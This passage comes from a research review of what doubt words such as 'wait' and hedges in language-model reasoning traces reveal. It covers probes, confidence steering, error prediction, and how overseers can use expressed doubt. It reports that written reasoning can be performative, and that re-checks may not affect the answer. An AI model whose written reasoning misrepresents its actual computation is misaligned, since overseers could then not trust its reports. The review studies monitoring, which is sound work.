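A probe may also be detecting the word the model is about to write. A model that is about to name an option has to represent it, whether or not it will choose it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested this by training two probes on the same activations, one to predict the candidate about to be named and the other to predict the final answer. The activations came from Qwen3.5-4B solving synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers, just before it first named a wrong one. The next-candidate probe was right 96.6% of the time, against a baseline of 23.4%, while the final-answer probe was right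 22.1% of the time, against 18.6%. The final answer became easy to predict only when the model was about to write it. Accuracy was at chance 16 tokens before the answer appeared in the conclusion, and 85.7% one token before.

Han and colleagues found the opposite under conditions closer to those of *Reasoning Theater*, using an attention probe on Qwen3-8B's reasoning about MMLU questions. The probe beat the baseline by 63 points when predicting the model's final answer, and by 23 points when predicting the option the model was about to name. Before the model had mentioned any option, the probe already predicted the final answer 40 points better than the baseline. When the model was wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one only 12% of the time, so its accuracy didn't come simply from solving the questions. These results support the finding that answers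 to easy questions are readable early. The model, task and probe all differed between the two experiments, so it isn't clear which difference reversed the result.

Information that a probe can read may also be hard to use for controlling the model. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, probes could read the carries in addition problems from a model's activations. The researcher replaced those activations with ones from a problem with the opposite carry, but in 64 attempts the model never gave the answer the new carry implied. The researcher may have replaced activations in the wrong place, so the model may still use the information.

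Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with decisions about whether to use a software tool. A probe could sometimes read the decision before the model wrote any reasoning, and steering the model along the probe's direction reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and test. The model then often justified the new decision in its written reasoning. The early decision can evidently influence the outcome, but the size of the effect varies widely.

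Boppana and colleagues have two replies to doubts about their probe. The first is that a probe might combine clues in a way the model never does, but a forced answer comes from the model itself. When the two disagreed at the start of R1's traces on MMLU-Redux, forced answers predicted the final choice better than the probe did. So the model could already produce its eventual answer, regardless of what the probe detected.

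The other reply is early exit, which tests whether the remaining text was needed. The researchers stopped each trace when the probe reached 95% confidence and took the probe's prediction as the answer. Boppana and colleagues report these results in their online summary:

| Model and test | Tokens saved | Accuracy, as a share of normal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 33.4% | 100.8% |
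| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 26.1% | 98.2% |

Most of the discarded text clearly made no difference to whether the answer was right, but some of it may have. If a model normally gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, keeping 96.7% of its accuracy means losing about 30 right answers. The Python example shows how this can happen, since the probe's confidence reached 90% before the model found a reason to change its answer. Forced answers and early exit show that the later reasoning was usually unnecessary, but they don't show that the model had stopped using it.

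Boppana and colleagues add that "performative" does not imply deception. They write that if only accuracy matters, it may be rational for a model to keep reasoning when it is already confident.

### Changing a model's confidence

Researchers have to change a model's confidence to find out whether it affects expressed doubt. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) changed confidence in three 32-billion-parameter models at the points where a model had just proposed an answer. The models wrote a word such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm" after 52% to 62% of intermediate proposals, but after at most 2% of the final proposals in their reasoning traces.

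They built their measure of confidence in four steps:

1. After each proposed answer, they added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is".
2. They recorded the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one.
3. They divided the proposals into high and low confidence at the median.
4. They averaged the activations at the end of the added sentence for each group and subtracted the low average from the high one.

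The result is a direction for steering, as in the experiments on re-checking. Using a model's own confidence rating to find this direction is reasonable if the rating reflects something the model had already represented. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) provides evidence that it does, finding that models represent confidence while generating an answer, before anyone asks them for a rating.

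Cheng and colleagues compared this confidence direction with a commitment direction, which they computed from the difference between final and earlier proposals. They steered along each direction and measured the chance that the next token was a backtracking word, as well as how far steering could move the model's confidence rating.

| Model | Direction | Backtracking, steered towards doubt | Backtracking, steered away from doubt | Range of movement in the 0–9 rating |
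|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Confidence | +36 points | −22 points | 4.7 |
| | Commitment | +26 | −30 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | Confidence | +42 | −22 | 4.3 |
| | Commitment | +40 | −24 | 1.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Confidence | +40 | −34 | 6.1 |
| | Commitment | +43 | −38 | 0.6 |

Changing a model's confidence changed its backtracking about as much as steering with the direction built to control backtracking. But steering with that direction barely changed the model's rating of its answer. Low confidence can therefore produce doubt words, but so can something else that leaves the rating almost unchanged. The same model could then express both informative and performative doubt.

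Confidence tends to rise over the course of a trace, so the direction might have encoded only position in the trace. To check, the researchers rebuilt the direction from high- and low-confidence proposals at similar positions. This removed 83% of the difference in position between the two groups, and the new direction kept 89% of the original's effect on backtracking.

The effect carried over to longer stretches of text. When the researchers kept confidence high after an intermediate proposal, the models wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens and proposed an answer about four fewer times, while keeping it low added about 2,500 tokens and nearly five proposals. Much of the extra checking did not help. When Olmo's proposal was wrong but Olmo had shown it could correct it, lowering confidence raised the rate of reaching the right answer from 16% to 18%. Lowering confidence also made Olmo lose more of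 the right answers that were at risk, raising the loss rate from 7% to 9%.

The wording had an effect too. When Cheng and colleagues replaced a final proposal with a hedged sentence such as "Perhaps the answer is X", the chance of a backtracking word rose by 30 to 33 points. Part of the increase may come from the disruption of replacing text, since a neutral replacement raised the chance by 9.5 points in Qwen3-32B. Still, an expression of doubt can apparently help cause a re-check, even when the doubt didn't come from the model.

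Confidence may matter less in normal use. Without steering, the models' own confidence ratings were only weakly correlated with whether they stopped at a proposal (0.15, out of a possible maximum of about 0.59). In traces that ended in a wrong answer, the correlation was almost zero. The activations' position along the confidence direction correlated more strongly with stopping in Olmo (0.49) and Qwen (0.64), both trained with reinforcement learning, but not at all in the distilled model. Models also sometimes stopped without being confident, remarking on how long they had already been working.

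Confidence more clearly affects a simpler choice outside long reasoning traces, whether to answer a question or abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used steering to vary confidence in Google's Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained 66.5% of the time at the lowest confidence setting and 7.0% at the highest.

### When a first guess conflicts with the working

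A model can have a real internal reason for doubt even when its written answer is right. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li et al., 2026) proposes that a model forms a quick guess as soon as it reads a question, and that a conflict between this guess and its later reasoning prompts further checking. For the number of r's in "strawberry", for instance, R1's quick guess was 2. It then worked out the correct answer, 3, but kept re-checking.

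To measure the guess, the researchers made the model answer each question 64 times without reasoning. For numerical questions, they calculated the average distance between these direct answers $a_i$ and the final answer:

$$D = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{64} |a_i - a_{\text{final}}|$$

If 48 direct answers are 2, 16 are 3 and the final answer is 3, then $D$ is 0.75. For multiple-choice questions, the measure is the share of direct answers that differ from the final one.

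The tests used R1, QwQ-32B and a distilled 14B model on letter counting, logic puzzles and AIME problems. In the half of the questions with the larger conflict between the model's direct answer and its final answer, traces were 21% to 43% longer. Reflection words also became more common as the conflict grew. Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain this, because within each task the models took about as long to reach their first answer whatever the size of the conflict. The measure is less convincing on AIME, because direct answers were almost never right there and their distance from the final answer depends partly on how large that answer is.

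In one of two further tests of this explanation on the 14B model, the researchers deleted the question as soon as the model had written a first answer. This shortened the remaining text by 31% to 53%, while accuracy fell slightly on letter counting and rose on the other tasks. They attribute the shortening to the question no longer reviving the first guess, and report that the model's attention to the question was more than four times higher when it wrote reflective text. But the text could also have been shorter because the model had less to check its answer against.

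The other intervention changed the guess itself. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 50 rewordings of a statement about a letter-counting question, then tested it on that question. For comparison, they fine-tuned it on statements about unrelated questions.

| Questions tested | Statement used in fine-tuning | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess originally close to the final answer | Wrong, about this question | 454.9 | 83.4% |
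| | Wrong, about other questions | 355.5 | 89.5% |
| Guess originally far from the final answer | Right, about this question | 412.1 | 76.6% |
| | Right, about other questions | 600.8 | 67.0% |

Planting a wrong guess made the traces 28% longer, and planting the right one made them 31% shorter. This is good evidence that the guess affects the amount of checking, though it comes from one distilled model on a simple task.

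On this account, "Wait" after a correct answer can reflect a real disagreement inside the model, even if the re-check is wasted because the guess was wrong. But the account can't explain all such doubt. Models wrote some reflection words even when their guess agreed with the final answer, and Dang and colleagues attribute these mainly to routine checking. A conflicting guess also doesn't easily explain the inflections that Boppana and colleagues found in R1's most confident traces, since the probe had predicted the same answer from the beginning.

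## How well doubt words predict errors

Doubt words in a model's reasoning predict errors modestly well, whether or not they affect the answer. In one model, "wait" appeared about three times as often after a planted mistake as after correct working. In a study of seven other models, reasoning traces with no hedging led to correct answers 96% of the time. Hedges in final answers predict errors much less well, because most wrong answers contain none.

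### "Wait" as an alarm

A reader who treats "wait" as an alarm needs to know two rates. The hit rate (HR) is the share of errors that "wait" follows, and the false-alarm rate (FA) is the share of correct steps that it follows. A model can raise its hit rate just by writing "wait" more often, so researchers also use two measures from signal detection theory. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the alarm separates errors from correct steps, and the criterion, $c$, measures how readily it goes off:

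$$d' = z(\text{HR}) - z(\text{FA}), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(\text{HR}) + z(\text{FA})\big]$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a position on a standard normal curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. If "wait" is equally common after errors and after correct steps, $d'$ is zero. A positive $c$ means the model tends not to write "wait", and a negative $c$ means it tends to write it.

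To measure these rates, Kou and colleagues took correct partial solutions and made a copy of each with one arithmetic error added. They had the model continue both versions and recorded whether "wait" appeared within two sentences. The table compares the OLMo-3 base model with OLMo-3 RL-Zero, in which reinforcement learning had more than doubled the frequency of "wait".

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
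|---|---|---|
| **Hit rate** | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| **False-alarm rate** | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| **Sensitivity, $d'$** | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| **Criterion, $c$** | 0.46 | 0.01 |

For the trained model, $z(0.737)$ is 0.63 and $z(0.254)$ is −0.66, so $d'$ is 1.29 and $c$ is about 0.01. Training made the model's doubt words better at separating errors from correct steps, and also made the model express doubt more readily.

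In this test, half of the partial solutions contained an error. Errors are probably much rarer in an ordinary trace, and that changes what a single "wait" is worth. Suppose 5% of steps are wrong. The chance of an error, given that the trained model has written "wait", is then

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.737}{0.05 \times 0.737 + 0.95 \times 0.254} \approx 13\%$$

The same calculation for 1,000 steps, 50 of them wrong, gives these results:

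| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| **"Wait" after a wrong step** | 24 | 37 |
| **"Wait" after a correct step** | 189 | 241 |
| **Chance of an error, given "wait"** | 11% | 13% |
| **Chance of an error, given no "wait"** | 3.4% | 1.8% |

Even in the trained model, about seven in eight uses of "wait" would follow a correct step. Training hardly changed the chance that "wait" follows an error, because the trained model uses the word more often after correct steps as well as after wrong ones. A step without "wait" after it is more likely to be correct in the trained model than in the base model, since the trained model misses far fewer errors. If 30% of steps were wrong, as they might be on a very hard problem, the chance of an error before "wait" would be 55% in the trained model and 50% in the base model.

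These figures may overstate how well doubt words predict errors. Kou and colleagues planted only arithmetic errors, and a wrong number is easier to notice than a misread question or a bad choice of method. In Essential AI's experiments, models also corrected planted mistakes more readily than their own, so the hit rate for a model's own errors could be lower.

### Hedging and checking across a whole trace

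Most users want to know whether the final answer is wrong, not whether a particular step is. Researchers usually judge such predictions by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If someone picks one wrong answer and one right answer at random, the AUROC is the chance that the wrong one has the higher doubt score, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. For an alarm that either goes off or doesn't, it is

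$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \text{HR} - \text{FA})$$

On this scale, "wait" scores 0.64 in the OLMo-3 base model and 0.74 after reinforcement learning, though only for planted errors in single steps.

Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, scored whole traces by comparing how much a model hedges with how much it checks. Models differ in how they phrase doubt, so the researchers built separate word lists for each one:

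1. They asked several language models for words that express uncertainty and words that express checking, and kept those on which the models agreed.
2. They collected 90 traces from the model under study, without marking the answers, and listed every phrase of one to three words that occurred in at least nine of them.
3. They used an embedding model, which represents meanings as lists of numbers, to measure whether each phrase was closer to the uncertainty words or to the checking words. They discarded phrases that were not clearly closer to either.

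If $h$ is the number of hedges in a trace and $v$ the number of checking phrases, the hedge-to-verify ratio is

$$\text{HVR} = \frac{h}{v + 1}$$

A trace with four hedges and one "let me check" has a ratio of 2. With three checks, the ratio falls to 1. The full SELFDOUBT score combines this ratio with the percentage confidence the model states beside its answer.

Pandey and colleagues tested seven models on three multiple-choice benchmarks, for 21 combinations. The table gives average AUROC. Semantic entropy measures how much ten separate answers to the same question differ in meaning, so it takes about ten times as much computation as the other measures.

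| Measure | All 21 combinations | Full traces only | Trace summaries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELFDOUBT (ratio and stated confidence) | 0.790 | 0.798 | 0.778 |
| Trace length and stated confidence | 0.775 | 0.766 | 0.788 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio | 0.751 | 0.767 | 0.729 |
| Stated confidence | 0.745 | 0.748 | 0.742 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.741 | 0.757 | 0.720 |
| Trace length | 0.696 | 0.674 | 0.726 |

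Doubt words clearly help predict errors, and adding them to a model's stated confidence improves the prediction. But replacing the words with trace length gave nearly the same result overall, with no statistically significant difference. The words did have a statistically significant advantage over length for the four models whose full traces were available. The other three were commercial models that show only a condensed summary of their reasoning, which may leave out much of the hedging.

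Traces with no hedges made up 25.4% of the total, and 96.1% of them ended in the right answer. Accuracy across all traces was about 80.5%, so it must have been about 75% for traces with at least one hedge. The absence of hedges is therefore strong evidence that an answer is right, but a hedge is only weak evidence of an error, since most hedged answers were also right.

Part of this gap may come from differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast produced 29% of traces but 60% of those without hedges. If they are also more accurate than the others, pooling the models exaggerates how well a lack of hedging predicts that a given trace is right. The pattern still holds within most models. In Qwen3-14B, for instance, 74 of the 77 traces without hedges were right.

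Pandey and colleagues also inspected the 54 unhedged answers that the benchmarks marked as wrong, and judged only eight to be real errors. They attributed the rest to faulty answer keys, formatting problems or ambiguous questions, and therefore put the accuracy of unhedged traces at 99.4%. But they did not check whether any of the other 1,330 answers were wrongly marked correct, so 96.1% is the safer figure.

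To use the score, a system could accept every unhedged answer and accept hedged ones only if they score above a chosen threshold. At the researchers' default threshold, a system using this rule answered 70.7% of the questions with 89.7% accuracy and deferred the rest.

These results are mainly about hedges like "maybe", because the published SELFDOUBT word lists do not include "wait", according to Kou and colleagues. The difference between hedges and self-corrections seems to matter. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compared right and wrong traces after adjusting for length, the model and the problem. On H-ARC, a set of abstract grid puzzles, wrong traces contained about 0.4 more hedges per 1,000 characters. On another task the difference was in the same direction but could easily have been due to chance. Self-correction phrases showed no clear link with errors on either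 task. One explanation is that a self-correction can mean the model has just made a mistake or has just fixed one.

### Early repairs and late clusters

The timing of a re-check can help distinguish these cases. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) studied 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of the 60 problems in the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The same model, with its reasoning mode switched off, scored each line for how strongly it backtracked. A line that ended in "Let me check" scored 15, while "Wait, wait, maybe my error is in the initial steps" scored 70.

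A line counts as a backtrack if it scores above a chosen cut-off. A burst is a run of two or more backtracks, each beginning within 500 words of the previous one. For example, backtracks at words 2,000, 2,300 and 2,700 form one burst, and another at word 6,000 stands alone. The table uses cut-off scores of 50 and 60, and gives a range where their results differ.

| | AIME 2024, right | AIME 2024, wrong | AIME 2025, right | AIME 2025, wrong |
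|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Traces with any backtrack** | 77–80% | 98–99% | 81–84% | 98–99% |
| **Median position of the first backtrack** | word 2,500 | word 3,500 | word 2,100 | word 3,500 |
| **Bursts per trace** | 1.2 | 3.9–4.0 | 1.3–1.4 | 3.3–3.4 |
| **Chance that a line in the last 5% of the trace backtracks** | 1.6–1.7% | 9.5–9.9% | 1.0–1.2% | 5.0–5.3% |

A single early backtrack is weak evidence of an error, because most correct traces contain one, and it tends to come earlier in correct traces than in wrong ones. Repeated backtracking near the end predicts errors much better. Wrong traces were about five times as likely to be backtracking in their final stretch. This comparison doesn't depend on wrong traces being longer, because it divides every trace into the same number of parts. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi found the same general pattern in 11 other combinations of model and dataset.

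Problem difficulty could again explain much of the difference. Backtracking near the end of a trace is also a special case, because a model that has found a convincing answer usually finishes by writing it up, while one that hasn't may still be revising when it gives up or reaches its length limit. Late backtracking may therefore show mainly that the model never settled on an answer, which is useful to know but may come too late to save much computation.

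The researchers compared bursts with a simple length limit. On AIME 2024, discarding every trace over 12,000 words removed 30% of the traces and raised accuracy among the rest from 73.2% to 80.6%. On AIME 2025, it removed 39% and raised accuracy from 64.5% to 71.7%. The researchers describe such limits as strong competition once a trace is complete. Bursts worked better as a rule for stopping early, when a trace was between 2,000 and 8,000 words long.

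### Length and token-level uncertainty

Longer reasoning traces have more room for doubt words, so length may account for some of the difference that Ding and colleagues found between right and wrong responses. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark. But the two groups overlapped heavily, so length is a weak predictor of whether a single answer is right.

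How well length predicts errors depends heavily on the questions. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.838 and 0.929 for length on MATH-500, far above the 0.696 that Pandey and colleagues found on their benchmarks. Length predicted errors just as well in models without reasoning training as in reasoning models. But when the researchers fitted the measure on one benchmark and applied it to another, its AUROC fell by 0.079 to 0.220, more than any other signal they measured. Pandey and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions, so it isn't known whether hedges would still beat length on open-ended mathematics problems.

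Token-level uncertainty is another possible explanation for doubt words. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) examined the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy in each trace and found that "maybe", "perhaps", "wait" and "check" were especially common among them. This links doubt words only to the model's uncertainty about the next word. A model can be uncertain whether to write "Wait" or "So" but sure of the answer, because both words can introduce the same conclusion.

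Entropy over a whole trace can still predict errors. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, measured uncertainty at every token in five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They summarised each trace by its average uncertainty in the early, middle and late parts, the slope of the decline and how linear the decline was. In correct traces, uncertainty fell more steeply and less linearly. A classifier trained on these features reached an AUROC of up to 0.807 on grade-school mathematics, and 0.801 using only the first 300 tokens. On a set of logic puzzles, its AUROC ranged from 0.799 in one model to 0.519, close to chance, in another.

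The best predictor of errors also varies by benchmark. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested a reasoning model on two sets of yes-or-no questions about images. Trace length predicted errors better on one set (0.686, against 0.636 for entropy over the trace), and entropy predicted them better on the other (0.768, against 0.630 for trace length).

Doubt words have a practical advantage over token-level measures because users can count them in the text, while commercial services generally don't reveal token probabilities for a model's reasoning. Grünefeld and colleagues also needed answers marked right or wrong to train their classifier, whereas SELFDOUBT's word lists need only unmarked traces.

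### Doubt and stated confidence

Doubt in a model's reasoning trace may also affect the confidence it reports when a user asks for it. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* by editing traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on two sets of factual questions. In one version, GPT-4.1 removed or reworded phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" and kept everything else as close to the original as possible. In another, it cut all backtracking and alternative ideas, leaving only a straight path to the final answer. The researchers gave each edited trace back to the model, which then answered and chose one of ten confidence levels.

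They measured calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. For answers grouped by confidence level, the expected calibration error is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of the $N$ answers that fall in group $b$, and $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ are that group's average accuracy and average confidence. A model that states 95% confidence in every answer and is right 75% of the time has an error of 0.20. AUROC in this table is the chance that a right answer gets higher stated confidence than a wrong one.

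| Trace given to the model | TriviaQA: calibration error | TriviaQA: AUROC | NonambigQA: calibration error | NonambigQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without uncertainty phrases | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without backtracking or alternatives | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No reasoning | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Editing the trace changed the model's confidence but hardly changed its accuracy. Without the uncertainty phrases, the model became overconfident but was better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. On TriviaQA, it almost always chose a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and the 95% answers were usually right. The phrases therefore seem to lower the model's confidence in general, while the information about which answers are wrong seems to be elsewhere in the trace.

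Removing the backtracking and alternatives made both measures worse. This suggests that considering other answers matters more than hedging, but the edit also left only the text that supported the final answer, which would likely make the model more confident in it.

More reasoning doesn't reliably improve calibration. Yoon and colleagues found that calibration improved steadily over the course of a trace, but that budget forcing, which appends "Wait," to make the model keep reasoning, did not necessarily improve it further. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared low, medium and high reasoning settings in two older commercial models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. On GPQA, a higher setting raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly and calibration error rose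 much more, as the models became more confident in their wrong answers.

These findings are compatible because reasoning improves calibration when it uncovers something relevant to the answer, such as another plausible answer or an overlooked condition. If a question only tests recall, a model that doesn't know the fact can't derive it, and further reasoning may only elaborate on the guess. High confidence after a long trace full of re-checks therefore doesn't prove that the re-checks found support for the answer.

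### Hedges in final answers

Many users never see the trace, and the final answer alone gives them much less information for judging whether it is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version missing a key detail. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Human raters marked the answers and noted whether each contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might".

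The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so hedges were informative. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers. But the AUROC was 0.56, barely better than chance, because the models hedged so rarely that most pairs of right and wrong answers did not differ in whether they were hedged.

The models didn't clearly hedge more when a question lacked its key detail and they had to guess what it was about. They asked for clarification on about a third of these questions. When they answered anyway, they were wrong 52.0% of the time. They hedged 27.3% of those wrong answers, compared with 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

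*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) found a similar problem in a system that presents a model's own knowledge alongside what a source says. A Qwen model's answers were right 79.9% of the time when it expressed confidence, 41.7% with phrases like "I believe", and 28.3% with phrases like "not sure". Accuracy fell as expressed doubt increased, but 67% of the answers expressed neither confidence nor doubt, and 58.7% of those were right. A Llama model showed the same pattern, but only 29% of its answers lacked such wording.

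Making models hedge whenever they are uncertain might not solve this. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), models placed pieces in a shared task and rated how likely each option was. The uncertainty in these ratings separated wrong placements from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.66. Hedging whenever uncertainty was above its median would have flagged 57% to 68% of the wrong placements, but also 41% to 48% of the right ones.

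Hedges may predict errors better when a model has to give reasons. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) had four commercial models label teachers' remarks in classroom transcripts and briefly justify each label. Across 30,300 labels, justifications for wrong labels were about five times as likely to rely on words like "might" and "could". These justifications were not reasoning traces.

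The evidence doesn't establish that models express doubt while reasoning and then leave it out of the answer, because Sadi and colleagues used different models and questions from the studies of reasoning traces. They also ran their models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting and told them to be concise, which probably discouraged hedging. A direct test would compare the hedges in a model's trace with those in its final answer to the same question.

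### Calibrating for each model and checkpoint

The same number of doubt words doesn't mean the same thing in every model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote no hedges in 53.3% of the traces that Pandey and colleagues examined, while Qwen3-4B wrote none in only 4.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote none in 0.9%, or seven traces, and only four of those were right. A rule that accepts every unhedged answer would therefore accept about half of Claude's answers but almost none of Gemini's. Pandey and colleagues also warn that the rule could become unreliable if a prompt or a training change suppresses hedging, since traces would then lack hedges for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

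A single model's use of a word can vary just as much. OLMo-3 RL-Zero wrote "wait" 17.1 times per 1,000 tokens on GSM8K, 7.4 times on AIME 2024 and 0.2 times on MMLU-Pro, where Kou and colleagues included worked examples in the prompt. GSM8K is much easier than AIME, so a higher rate did not mean harder problems. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 raised the rate on MATH-500 from 12.4 to 76.5, and many of those responses reached the length limit.

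Further training can change how a model uses doubt words in response to errors, or barely affect it. When Kou and colleagues counted any revision word, including "hmm" and "actually", sensitivity in OLMo-3 RL-Zero rose from 0.57 to 1.09 and the criterion fell from 0.11 to −0.24. In OLMo-3 Think, which had learned from reasoning traces before its reinforcement learning, sensitivity rose from 0.82 to 1.02 and the criterion hardly changed. In the 32-billion-parameter version, sensitivity fell slightly and the model became a little slower to use the words. Developers can't predict the direction of the change just from knowing that a model was trained further, but they can easily repeat the planted-error test because it needs only the model's output.

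Using an old calibration on a new checkpoint can cause large mistakes. In the earlier example with 5% of steps wrong, the OLMo-3 base model would write "wait" after 21% of steps and the trained model after 28%. Suppose someone knows the base model's hit and false-alarm rates and uses them to work out how many of the trained model's steps are wrong. If $e$ is the share of wrong steps, they would solve

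$$0.471\,e + 0.199\,(1 - e) = 0.278$$

This gives an error rate of about 29%, nearly six times the true figure, even though the trained model's "wait" is the better alarm.

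## What an overseer can infer from expressed doubt

An overseer is a person or system that decides whether to use a model's work, such as a user, a paid reviewer or a second AI. Expressed doubt can help an overseer choose which answers to check first, but it is a poor reason to reject an answer outright. Nor should an overseer trust an answer just because it expresses no doubt, unless they know how that model behaves. In experiments, people rejected correct work when an AI hedged in the wrong places, and some AI overseers rejected more correct work when it came with a detailed account of how carefully it had been done.

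### Treating doubt as a warning

Expressed doubt indicates only that an answer is riskier than the same model's other answers to similar questions. In the traces that Pandey and colleagues studied, about 25% of answers were wrong when the trace contained a hedge, compared with about 4% when it didn't. Suppose a check costs $1 and always reveals an error. Checking a hedged answer is worthwhile if an error would cost more than about $4, and checking an unhedged answer is worthwhile if an error would cost more than about $26. If an error would cost an amount between those two, the overseer should check only the hedged answers. Rejecting every hedged answer without checking would discard about three right answers for each wrong one.

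This use of doubt fails if the overseer takes the error rates from a different model or an earlier checkpoint, or if the monitored model hedges in nearly every trace.

### Treating silence as safety

A lack of doubt is reassuring if the model usually expresses doubt when it is wrong, which requires it to notice a problem. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested this with simulated videos of physical events, such as a ball landing on a seesaw. Each answerable question had an unanswerable counterpart. In some unanswerable cases, a wall hid the outcome or the video ended too soon. In others, the video was intact but the question made no sense or asked about something the video couldn't show. The correct response to all the unanswerable questions was to say that the answer could not be determined. With ordinary instructions, 16 models that take images and text did so between 3%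 and 49% of the time.

The researchers then examined about 100 failures from each of several models. In the three that wrote out their reasoning, only 17% to 24% of the failed traces expressed any doubt about the evidence, so a reader would have had no warning of most failures. In all the models examined, most failures also included descriptions of things that were not in the video. One response gave exact times for an object's collision with a wall and its rebound, although the object's motion was entirely hidden.

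Models detected a problem in the wording of a question about four times as often as they detected missing evidence in a video. For example, one model correctly responded that a colour has no weight when asked for "the weight of the red color". A model's failure to express doubt is therefore better evidence of safety when the text would reveal a problem than when the model would have to detect missing information.

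### Treating a written re-check as a real one

A written re-check is evidence that the model checked its work only if a different result would have changed what the model did next. A reader can't usually tell this from the wording. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a geometry problem. A model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup", and later "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". The first remark had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its final answer, which was correct. The second led it to find a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

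To measure this, Du and colleagues sampled 50 continuations from each point in each trace. A step's advantage is the change it makes in the share of continuations that reach the original answer. The remark about point A had an advantage of about 0.42. They call a step consequential if it changes this share by more than 0.1 in either direction, allowing for measurement error. In their main tests, on a small Qwen3 model with its reasoning mode switched off, only 1.8% of steps were consequential.

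They then asked other language models to pick out the consequential steps by reading the trace. The best judge did better than chance, but scored only about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Training the judges helped mainly with traces that ended in a wrong answer. In those traces, 55% to 60% of the steps that the stronger trained judges ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, compared with 8% to 16% in traces that ended in a right answer.

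*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by removing steps from traces. Probes of the model's activations could distinguish the steps it needed from those it didn't, but the text alone was not enough to tell them apart accurately. Neither paper's main comparison used human readers, who might do better or worse than a language model.

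A re-check with no advantage may still be genuine, because it might have caught an error if there had been one. Du and colleagues also point out that a step can be logically necessary but have no advantage, because the model would have written something equivalent anyway. Steps that dealt with uncertainty were among the kinds most often consequential in correct answers, which agrees with Bogdan and colleagues' resampling results. A reader can therefore expect expressions of doubt to matter more often than most kinds of step, but can't tell which ones mattered.

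The words are even less reliable when they don't come from the model's own reasoning. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compares a base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning, which wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response. When the researchers forced the base model to write "Wait" wherever it was among the five likeliest next tokens, accuracy on 120 AIME problems fell to 6.25%. All 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong, though the insertions didn't necessarily cause all of those failures, because responses that were already going badly may have received more of them. A reader who counted "Wait" would still have seen about as much apparent checking as in the trained model's work.

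An overseer who needs to know whether a calculation is right should therefore repeat it, preferably without looking at the model's working.

### Treating resolved doubt as a repaired error

When a model raises a doubt and then settles it, the overseer can reasonably believe that it fixed a problem if the text identifies what was wrong, the correction holds up when someone else works through it, and the final answer uses the corrected result. The last condition can fail even when the others hold. Zhao and colleagues found cases where models wrote out a correct check and then followed the altered working that came before it.

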